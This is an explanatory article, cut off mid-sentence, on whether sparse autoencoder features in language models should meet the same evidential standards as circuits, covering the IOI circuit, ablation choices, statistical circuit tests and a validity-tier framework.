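# Whether sparse autoencoder features should meet the same standards of evidence as circuits

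## What circuits and sparse autoencoder features are

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good. Nobody writes the network's procedures by hand, so researchers have to recover them afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) splits that work into decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions.

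Interpretability researchers make two main kinds of claim about neural networks. The first is that a circuit, a set of connected components inside the network, carries out some task. The second is about features, which are directions that a small auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), picks out in the numbers the main network computes. Researchers who propose circuits have a list of quantitative tests to run. Those who propose features have mostly pointed to the texts that activate a feature, a short label, and how the output changes when someone turns the feature up. Researchers disagree about whether both kinds of claim should meet the same standard of evidence.

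### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts, at each token, which one comes next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel because it does no processing and the layers exchange information through it.

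A layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each attention head moves information between positions in the text by reading from the residual stream at one token and writing to it at another. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs are added together. The MLP handles each token's vector separately and passes it through a row of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum and applies a simple nonlinear function to it, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, with higher logits for more probable tokens. An activation is the vector at any one of these places for a given layer, token and input.

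Every component reads from the residual stream and writes to it through linear maps (leaving aside a normalisation step). Rotating the whole space, and all the matrices to match, would therefore leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the stream's individual coordinates are not special. If the stream contains meaningful units, they are directions, and the architecture does not determine which ones.

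### Circuits and the sentence about Mary and John

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the best-known circuit in a language model in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct continuation is "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the model's logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

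Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Their circuit has 26 attention heads, and they describe it as implementing a short algorithm: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Duplicate Token Heads, active at the second "John", signal that the name has already appeared. S-Inhibition Heads pass this signal to the end of the sentence, where they steer the attention of the Name Mover Heads away from "John". The Name Movers copy the name they attend to, in this case "Mary". Wang and colleagues tested this copying directly by feeding each Name Mover the vector of a name. The same name was among the top five logits in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

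Their nodes are whole attention heads. They note that an earlier definition, from Chris Olah and colleagues in 2020, was finer-grained and used features as the nodes of a circuit, so circuits and features have a common origin.

To find out what a circuit computes by itself, researchers have to ablate, or switch off, everything outside it. Zero ablation sets a component's output to 0. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the usual average. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs. For the indirect object identification (IOI) task, they averaged over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another, randomly drawn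 input, so the replacement is a value the component actually produces.

Activation patching also moves values between inputs, but the researcher usually chooses the pair. The researcher runs the network on both inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as expected. If the logit difference falls sharply when a head's output from a sentence with three random names is copied into the run about Mary and John, that head was carrying information the task needs. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced to trace their circuit backwards from the logits, limits the change to selected paths out of the component.

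They then judged the circuit on its faithfulness, completeness and minimality, the criteria that have since become the reference point for circuit claims.

### Superposition, or why researchers gave up on neurons

Attention heads and neurons are parts of the architecture, and they often have more than one function. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that attention heads are polysemantic too.

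A leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated in very small networks. The idea is that a network can store more properties of its input than it has dimensions, by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions be slightly less than perpendicular. In one of their experiments a network had to squeeze five properties into two numbers and then rebuild them. With $x$ for the list of properties, it computed

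$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

When the properties were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When each property was rare, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference, since the presence of one property now looks like a faint presence of others. However, rare properties rarely occur together, and the ReLU with a negative bias filters out faint signals. These results come from toy networks on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much carries over to real networks.

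One response to superposition would be to train networks without it. Bricken and colleagues tried this but gave it up because training can favour polysemantic neurons even without superposition. Suppose a single neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires in two and the model gives their tokens equal probability, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$, so training would favour the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues instead looked for directions in an already trained network. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) took the same approach at about the same time.

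### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned set, its dictionary. The version in Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, is typical. For an activation $x$ and a dictionary of $F$ directions $d_1,\dots,d_F$, an encoder computes how strongly each feature is active and a decoder adds the directions back up:

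$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Training adjusts the encoder weights $w_i$, the directions $d_i$ and the biases to minimise the average over many activations of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert.$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most features to zero on any given token, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Multiplying by the length of $d_i$ prevents the SAE from reducing the penalty by using tiny activations and very long directions. Later designs enforce sparsity differently, for instance by keeping a fixed number of features per input, but the overall method is the same.

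For example, suppose the activation is $x = (2.1, -0.9)$ and the dictionary has four directions. Each encoder vector equals its direction, every encoder bias is −0.1, and the decoder bias is zero.

| Feature | Direction | Before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.1 − 0.1 = 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −0.9 − 0.1 = −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −2.1 − 0.1 = −2.2 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.8 |

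The reconstruction is $2.0\,(1,0) + 0.8\,(0,-1) = (2.0, -0.8)$. It misses the activation by $(0.1, -0.1)$, a squared error of 0.02. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.28 and the loss is 0.30. Recovering the features this way depends on sparsity. If the network had written 2 units of direction 1 and 1 unit of direction 3 at once, the two would have partly cancelled to $(1, 0)$, and the SAE would have activated only feature 1, at strength 0.9.

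This loss doesn't depend on what the network does next, so an SAE could achieve a low loss with directions that reflect patterns in the text but play no part in the network's computation. Bricken and colleagues raise this possibility and note that, because training doesn't use a feature's downstream effects, those effects can serve as a check on the feature. They also preferred the SAE to more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms because those might extract information from the activations that the network itself cannot.

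A researcher can edit an SAE feature and then let the rest of the network run. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), explains that adding only the resulting change to the original activation avoids side effects from the reconstruction. Ablating feature 4 in the example this way gives $(2.1, -0.1)$. Feeding in the edited reconstruction instead would give $(2.0, 0)$, and any change in the output would be partly due to the missing reconstruction error.

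Steering means using such an edit to push the model's output toward a desired result, either by adding a direction to the activation or by holding a feature at a chosen value, called clamping. Researchers often choose values well above any that occur naturally. If feature 1 had never exceeded 3 on real text, clamping it to 30, ten times that maximum, would move the example activation to $(30.1, -0.9)$.

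### What the first large feature claims rested on

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. For a handful of these features, they tried to show that the feature fires only in the context its label describes (specificity), that it fires whenever that context is present (sensitivity), that it has appropriate effects on the output, that it does not just copy a neuron, and that a similar feature appears in another model.

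The main example in "Towards Monosemanticity" is a feature that fires on Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25% at the weakest activations and 98% at activations above 5. The evidence for sensitivity was weaker, because the feature misses some Arabic script, such as the common prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature fires instead. Its overall correlation with a statistical detector of Arabic script was 0.74. Ablating the feature made Arabic tokens harder for the model to predict, and fixing it at its highest observed value made the model produce Arabic script. A second transformer, trained from a different random initialization, had a similar feature, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91.

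Bricken and colleagues say they picked these cases because they were easy to analyse; for example, a computer can recognise Arabic script from its character codes. To assess more typical features, one of them scored samples without knowing whether they came from features or neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. As a control, they randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. It found many features for single tokens, and others that they could make little sense of. When they replaced the MLP's real activations with the original SAE's output, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides.

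This was a good deal of evidence, some of it causal. It came from a model so shallow that features act on the logits almost linearly, which makes their effects far easier to interpret than in a deep network. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the network, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

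The strongest activating examples for the famous Golden Gate Bridge feature are nearly all mentions of the bridge. The feature also fires on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Character codes can't identify this kind of concept, so Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate around 1,000 activations for each feature they examined closely. The ratings ranged from 0, where the label is unrelated to the text, to 3, where it cleanly identifies the text. Strong activations scored high, while weak ones tended to occur on text about other landmarks and bridges.

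*Scaling Monosemanticity* narrowed the list of things to establish about a feature to specificity and influence on behaviour. It found sensitivity hard to measure at scale, because doing so requires an unbiased supply of texts about the concept. It reported only a spot check, in which the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired strongly on the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

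Templeton and colleagues tested the features' influence by clamping them, which means fixing their activations at chosen values. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, the model identified itself as the bridge. Another feature fires on errors in computer code. Clamping it high on a correct program made the model invent an error message, and clamping it to a large negative value on a faulty program made the model predict the output of the program without the bug. When they forced on a feature for addition in code that multiplied 1 by 2, the model gave the answer 3. That feature was also among the ten with the strongest attributions (estimates of how much each feature contributed to the output) when the model worked through real addition code, which is closer to evidence about ordinary computation than clamping is. Templeton and colleagues called the steering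 results compelling evidence that their interpretations match how the model uses the features, but later work has contested this inference. They also concede in their abstract that they had no rigorous way to tell whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

### Two claims

Written out in full, the claims have different shapes:

A circuit is a set of components that carries out a particular task in a model. A sparse autoencoder feature is a direction that the model uses as a variable and that has a particular meaning.

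For IOI, *C* is the 26 heads, *T* is supplying the name that occurs only once, and *M* is GPT-2 small. For the bridge feature, *d* is one direction among 34 million, *M* is Claude 3 Sonnet, and *L* is "the Golden Gate Bridge". The task in the circuit claim determines which inputs are relevant and which score to compare. The feature claim specifies no task, but it has two parts, and either can be true without the other. A network may rely on a direction that researchers have mislabelled, and a label may fit a direction that no later layer uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues write that a useful predictor need not identify a variable that the model uses.

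Many published circuits do not pass the tests that circuit researchers set themselves. Should a claim about a feature still have to pass those tests, or equivalent ones?

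## The tests for circuits, and how known circuits fare

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria, and all three use the same quantity. Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ a circuit. Let $C(X)$ be the logits that the model produces on a sentence $X$ when average values replace the output of every attention head outside $C$. The circuit's performance is its mean logit difference,

$$F(C) = \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[f(C(X);X)\big],$$

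where $X$ ranges over the IOI sentences and $f$ is the logit difference on a single sentence. For the full model, $F(M) = 3.56$.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. For the 26 heads the gap is 0.46, or 13% of the model's logit difference, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. Wang and colleagues set no threshold for "small". They also left every MLP running, because only attention heads move information between positions. But when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the wrong name had the higher logit. The 87% is therefore the performance of the 26 heads together with all of the model's MLPs.

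Faithfulness has a blind spot, which Wang and colleagues illustrate with an imaginary model. Suppose the model contains two separate subcircuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and either one is enough to do the task. Then $C_1$ is perfectly faithful by itself, although it leaves out half of what the model uses. Completeness is meant to catch this. It requires that the circuit and the model stay similar when the researcher removes the same heads from both:

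$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C.$$

If the proposed circuit is $C_1$ and $K$ is all of $C_1$, removing $K$ leaves the circuit empty, so it fails, while the model still has $C_2$ and succeeds. The large gap between them shows that the proposed circuit omitted $C_2$.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. They removed random subsets, whole classes of heads such as all the Name Movers, and subsets that a greedy search built one head at a time to maximize the gap. The gaps were small for the random subsets and the classes, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full logit difference. This percentage matches the faithfulness figure only by coincidence, and here a high number is bad. The subsets found by the greedy search usually mixed heads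 from several classes, and nobody has a good explanation for why removing them breaks the circuit but not the model. Wang and colleagues say that their circuit fails the most challenging tests.

Minimality requires every head $v$ in the circuit to make a difference in at least one situation. For each $v$ there must be some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit such that

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large.}$$

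The test uses the set $K$ because heads can be redundant. In a circuit containing both $C_1$ and $C_2$, removing a head from $C_1$ has no effect unless $C_2$ is removed too. All 26 heads passed, each changing the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference. The test is lenient because the researcher chooses $K$ separately for each head and 1% is only about 0.04. A head also passes if removing it improves the result. Two of the 26 are Negative Name Movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. After one was removed, removing the other raised the logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07.

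For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit of 13 heads, using only the main classes. It was more faithful than the full circuit despite missing known parts, with a faithfulness gap of 0.1 rather than 0.46. One likely reason is that it leaves out the Negative Name Movers, which reduce the logit difference. Removing random subsets or whole classes revealed that the naive circuit was incomplete, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

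Wang and colleagues found some of the missing parts by accident. To check that they had found all the Name Movers, they knocked out the three they knew of, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They added the eight with the largest effect to the circuit as Backup Name Movers, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Such compensation is a problem for any test that measures a component's importance by removing it.

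Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. They tested this by inserting a sentence that mentions the correct name again, such as "Mary had a good day" between a sentence about John and Mary going to the store and one in which John gives away some milk. The model then assigned the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. In a control where the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

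### What the heads' names rest on

The three formulas test only which heads belong to the circuit. The evidence for what each head does varies a good deal from one class of heads to the next.

The Name Movers have the best support. On average they give the correct name an attention probability of 0.59, and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit (a correlation above 0.81). They also do far better than an average head on the copying test described earlier. That test uses the head's weights to calculate what the head would write if it attended only to a name, so it doesn't depend on ablation. The Negative Name Movers pass the same test with the sign reversed, scoring 98% against 12% for an average head.

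For the S-Inhibition Heads, the evidence is an experiment on what they transmit. They could be telling the Name Movers which name to avoid (a token signal) or which position to avoid (a position signal). Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences in which one or both signals were reversed or, for the token signal, random. The resulting logit difference was close to

$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

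where each $S$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for a random name. The mean error was 7% of the normal logit difference. With both signals reversed, the logit difference was −3.16, so the model favoured the wrong name almost as strongly as it normally favours the right one. What makes the S-Inhibition Heads attend where they do remains unexplained.

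The evidence for the earlier heads is weaker. Duplicate Token Heads attend to previous copies of a token in random text, but Wang and colleagues list several checks of the weights that they did not have time to run. The Induction Heads are named for a behavior found in other work, where such heads continue a repeated pattern by predicting "B" after "A B … A". In the IOI circuit they instead help to signal where the repeated name first appeared, and how they do so is unknown. Only four of the eight Backup Name Movers closely resemble the heads they are supposed to back up.

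*Case Study*, an online assessment of the IOI circuit against about two dozen criteria, separates the claim that a head is in the circuit from the claim that it has a certain role. It rates the Name Mover label well supported because the weights independently confirm it. It also warns that the label suggests a more general function than anyone has shown, since a head that copies names in IOI sentences might not do so everywhere.

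Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research published in 2022, tests roles and membership together. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains how it relates to the simpler tests. The researcher writes down what each component is supposed to compute, then replaces activations with others that should leave the output unchanged if that account is right. For example, if a component is supposed to detect only whether a number is even, its activation on 4 can be replaced with its activation on 10. If the output changes, the account is wrong or incomplete. The procedure does this for components inside and outside the circuit, and it treats every path from input to output separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the full procedure impractical.

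Wang and colleagues did apply the same reasoning to one step of their circuit. They hypothesised that the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads pass on a name's position rather than the name itself. If so, the circuit should work equally well with these heads' outputs from a sentence that repeats a different name in the same position. Swapping in those outputs had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-Inhibition Heads, while swapping in outputs that carried a different position had at least 88%.

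### Six circuits against chance

None of the formulas specifies how large a gap is too large. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) addressed this by turning similar criteria into statistical tests and ran them on six circuits.

Four of the circuits, including IOI, come from trained transformers. The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The induction circuit, in a much smaller model, completes "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The docstring circuit, in another small model, predicts which argument comes next in the documentation of a Python function. The other two circuits are artificial and come from short programs that a compiler called Tracr translated directly into the weights of tiny transformers. One program reverses a sequence, and the other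 computes the proportion of tokens that are the letter x. Their correct circuits are known in advance.

Shi and colleagues define a circuit by its edges and not by its heads. Their equivalence test compares the circuit's score $s$ with the model's on each input. If the two are equivalent, each should win about half the time:

$$\left|\,P\big(s(C(X);Y) > s(M(X);Y)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right| < \epsilon.$$

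With their choice of $\epsilon = 0.1$, the circuit has to win between 40% and 60% of the time. The test counts wins regardless of size, so it rejects a circuit that falls slightly short on every input but can pass one with large errors in both directions.

The independence test runs the model without the circuit. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the remaining model's score should be statistically independent of the full model's score. Any dependence means that some relevant information remains outside the circuit.

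The minimality test deletes one edge at a time and measures the average change in the score. Shi and colleagues estimated the change to expect from a useless edge by adding a random path to the circuit and deleting one of the new edges, 1,000 or 10,000 times. Deleting an edge of the real circuit should change the score more than 90% of these random deletions did. The circuit fails if even one edge clearly falls short of this threshold, after a correction for the number of edges tested.

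| Circuit | Origin | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of x's | compiled | pass | pass | pass |
| Reversal | compiled | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | trained | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | trained | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | trained | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | trained | fail | fail | fail |

The two compiled circuits pass every test, which suggests that the standard is achievable. (The caption of the original results table reverses the meaning of the ticks, but the text is clear about which circuits passed.) A pass only means that the data did not contradict the ideal, and a poor circuit could pass if the sample were small enough. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens in the equivalence and independence tests. A failure on either of these tests is therefore more informative than a pass. The two circuits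 that fail all three tests are the only two from GPT-2 small; the others come from toy models.

The IOI circuit passed one minimality test and failed another, and the two results are compatible. Wang and colleagues tested heads, picked the most favourable background for each, and counted an effect of 1% as enough to pass. Shi and colleagues tested edges against a fixed background and a random baseline. A head can be necessary even if several of its connections are not. When Shi and colleagues deleted edges, starting with the least important, they could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit and about half of the greater-than circuit with little or no loss of faithfulness.

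Because the ideal tests are strict, Shi and colleagues added two that compare a circuit with random ones. To pass the sufficiency test, a circuit must be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a given size. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits with 30% of the edges. This is strong evidence that all four contain something the model needs for its task, because random circuits seem to match a proposed circuit's faithfulness only when they are large enough that they probably contain it.

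The partial necessity test asks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one of equal size. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from outside the circuit being tested, but the docstring circuit failed when they could come from anywhere in the model. For IOI and greater-than, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened when the replacement activations came from an altered version of the input, but not when Shi and colleagues used zeros. They conclude that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage from removing it.

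### The score depends on the ablation

That anomaly is one case of a wider problem. Measuring faithfulness requires switching off the rest of the model, and there are many defensible ways to do that. Miller and colleagues list six choices, including whether to ablate whole components or single edges, what values to put in their place, and whether to ablate at every token or only where, according to the circuit, nothing should be happening. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

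They then rescored the IOI circuit. The original 87% came from replacing whole heads with averages, separately for each token position. The proposed circuit is a set of edges, so ablating edges should be the fairer test. This gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100%, meaning that the circuit typically favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model does. Using activations from other sentences instead of averages lowered the score, though the difference was statistically significant only for heads, not for edges. Ablating at every position also lowered the score. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit favoured the wrong name. Miller and colleagues think that results like these would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in the circuit, and might have led them to include different edges.

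A circuit's score also depends on the order of averaging and dividing. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. One could instead compute the ratio for each sentence and average the ratios. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The first method gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. The second averages 75% and 200% and gives 137.5%. The second method also gave substantially higher scores on the real data.

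The example also shows how an average can hide errors that cancel out. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely across individual IOI sentences, with some outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The score is a ratio, so it can become very large when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. Scores were consistently higher when the sentence opened with the name that it later repeats. They interpret these results to mean that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual sentences. They found similar instability in the docstring circuit. That circuit also scored low when they ablated everything outside its specified positions, which suggests that important computation happens at positions the circuit leaves out.

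Miller and colleagues agree that some ablations suit a circuit better than others, since a circuit defined by edges should be tested on edges, but they argue that the choice of ablation also partly defines the task. Their clearest example is a compiled model that computes the proportion of x's, whose algorithm is undisputed. One edge in it carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. This information survives if the edge's value is replaced with one from another input, so the circuit needs the edge only when the replacement is zero. The two ablations therefore give different circuits, each correct for a slightly different task. In the IOI circuit, zero ablation tests for the components that determine that a name should come next, while mean ablation tests only the choice between the names, given that a name comes next.

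So a set of components carries out a task in a model only relative to a particular way of switching off the rest, which circuit claims usually leave out. Stating the method resolves some of the disagreement. An earlier study concluded that three automatic circuit-finding algorithms failed to recover the known circuits in two compiled models. It had defined the correct circuits by zero ablation, while the algorithms used resampled values. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both and had all three algorithms work on edges, each recovered the circuits perfectly.

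### The same task in different words

A circuit claim also says that the components carry out a task, and a task is broader than a set of templates. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task still works on another, using GPT-2 small and two much larger models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, where the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of them. The IOI variants, for example, use three people instead of two, the passive voice, or "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names.

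For each variant they used an automatic method to rank the model's edges by their estimated effect on the answer, and kept the top 5% as the circuit. They scored it with

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with nothing left intact. A score of 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than the empty circuit. A transfer counts as a failure if the imported circuit scores lower than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise can explain.

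Circuits transferred in both directions in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. In 86 pairs only one circuit worked on the other's variant, and in 7 neither did. For IOI on GPT-2 small, the setting of the best-known circuit, none of the seven pairs transferred both ways. Transfer between the names and letters variants failed in both directions. The names circuit scored 0.56 on letters, where the letters circuit scored 0.83, and the letters circuit scored 0.60 on names, where the names circuit scored 0.73. The drops were largest on entity binding. On Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the last, where that variant's own circuit scored 0.93.

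Rai and colleagues tested automatically found circuits of a fixed size, not the 26 heads. Some of the failures are slight. In one pair that counts as failing in both directions, the imported circuit still scored 0.92 against 0.98. When a circuit transfers in only one direction, one variant may need everything the other does and a little more. All nine pairs for sequence completion transferred in both directions, so not every rewording matters. The circuits that failed in both directions shared fewer edges than the rest, with a median overlap of 0.45 on a scale where 1 means identical. But two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant overlapped by only 0.58. Much of the difference in edges is therefore noise from the method, which makes the drop in faithfulness better evidence than the drop in overlap.

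A second experiment shows that a circuit can score high on faithfulness, the usual measure, even when it combines two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity binding prompts in equal parts and looked for a single circuit in Llama. The two tasks seem to use different mechanisms, because the addition circuit scores −0.17 on entity binding and the entity binding circuit scores 0.12 on addition. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as the circuits found for each task alone. Of its edges, 15% were shared only with the addition circuit, 55% only with the entity binding circuit and 28% with both. With a cruder method of ranking edges, the effect was absent in two of nine task pairs. Rai and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Gabriel Franco and colleagues, who found several circuits for IOI itself and argue for studying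 circuits prompt by prompt.

### The standard in practice

The IOI circuit has probably had more scrutiny than any other, but *Case Study* still rates the claim only as "causally suggestive", approaching the next grade up. It notes, among other gaps, that nobody has systematically checked whether removing the 26 heads also damages unrelated tasks, and that the 87% has no confidence interval. Other researchers have since found different circuits that are about as faithful.

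None of the four trained circuits that Shi and colleagues examined passes all of their ideal tests, but each does far better than a random circuit of the same size. In practice, the circuit standard is a set of tests that real circuits pass only in part, and the scores mean little unless the researcher also states the ablation and the prompts. The standard has been useful mainly because circuits can fail the tests and researchers publish the failures. Someone who wants to apply it to features therefore has to say whether a feature must pass such tests, which would be stricter than anything circuits have met, or whether the people who propose the feature must only run them and report the results.

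## The case for one standard

The case for holding features to the circuit standard is that researchers make causal claims about both. Calling 26 attention heads the IOI circuit means claiming that those heads cause GPT-2 small to supply the right name. Calling a direction a model's "deception" feature likewise means claiming that the direction causes part of what the model does when it deals with deception. Either claim could be wrong because the heads or the direction accompany the behaviour without contributing to it, or because many unrelated tasks also depend on them. Researchers test circuits for these errors, and nothing about a direction makes the errors less likely.

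A lower standard for features would also cause practical problems. Someone who hears that a model has a deception feature will probably assume that it activates when the model deceives, and may want to use it as an alarm. The usual evidence is that the texts that activate the feature most strongly involve deception. But the researcher chose the label by reading those texts, so its fit with them doesn't test it. The online assessment of the IOI circuit has a companion on SAE features as a class, also called *Case Study*, which makes this objection. It lists other labels that might fit the same texts, such as formal language combined with negation, or long sentences. A proper test would include texts that resemble deception without being deceptive, such as sarcasm and fiction. The researcher would also say beforehand what would count against the label, such as finding that turning the feature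 up did not make the output more deceptive.

In the strongest version of this view, features and circuits need the same kinds of evidence but can be tested with different formulas. The completeness test, for example, requires a set of parts, so it can't be applied to a single direction. But researchers can still check whether removing the direction impairs the behaviour, whether removing it leaves other behaviours intact, and whether a different method finds the same direction. The Name Mover label also came from looking at what the heads attended to, and it became credible when researchers confirmed it by examining the weights.

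### Five types of validity and five tiers

Both case studies apply a framework called Mechanistic Validity, which was online by May 2026 and has no named author. It addresses claims that component *C* implements computation *T* in model *M*. Circuit claims take this form, so applying the framework to features extends it. The framework sorts existing experiments by what they can establish, using 27 criteria in five groups, and offers no new experiments. According to Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types*, four of the groups come from a typology for experiments in social science and medicine, and the fifth is an addition for interpretability.

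| Type | What it covers | Example for a "deception" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Whether the claim names a coherent thing | Does the feature respond to deception but not to sarcasm? |
| Measurement | Whether the instrument is trustworthy | Does a retrained SAE find the feature again? |
| Internal | Whether the part causes the behaviour | Does removing the feature reduce deception? |
| External | Whether the result holds elsewhere | Does steering work on stories, code and other languages? |
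| Interpretive | Whether the wording fits the evidence | Would another label fit equally well? |

The types depend on one another. An unreliable measurement can't support a causal conclusion, for example, and a causal conclusion has to hold under the original conditions before anyone can generalise it. In one case, a seemingly impressive score of 0.48 for how well a network's activations matched a proposed variable was only slightly higher than the 0.44 that the same procedure gave for random vectors.

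Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* defines five tiers. A claim is Proposed once someone has stated it precisely enough to refute and has measured something relevant, even if only a correlation. It is Causally suggestive if ablating the part of the model it describes changes the behaviour more than ablating a random part of the same size. It is Mechanistically supported if the part is also sufficient for the behaviour and leaves unrelated behaviours largely intact. The result must also hold across prompts, ablation methods or random seeds, and the score must be reliable and have a published reference point. A Triangulated claim has support from at least two methods with different assumptions, such as reading the weights and patching activations. For a Validated claim, researchers know what every component does within a stated scope and have confirmed at least one new quantitative prediction.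 A claim can also fall outside these tiers, as Underdetermined if it has equally well-supported rivals or Disconfirmed if the evidence contradicts it.

A claim moves up only when it meets every condition of the next tier, and partial progress does not place it between tiers. There is also a weakest-link rule, which can be written as
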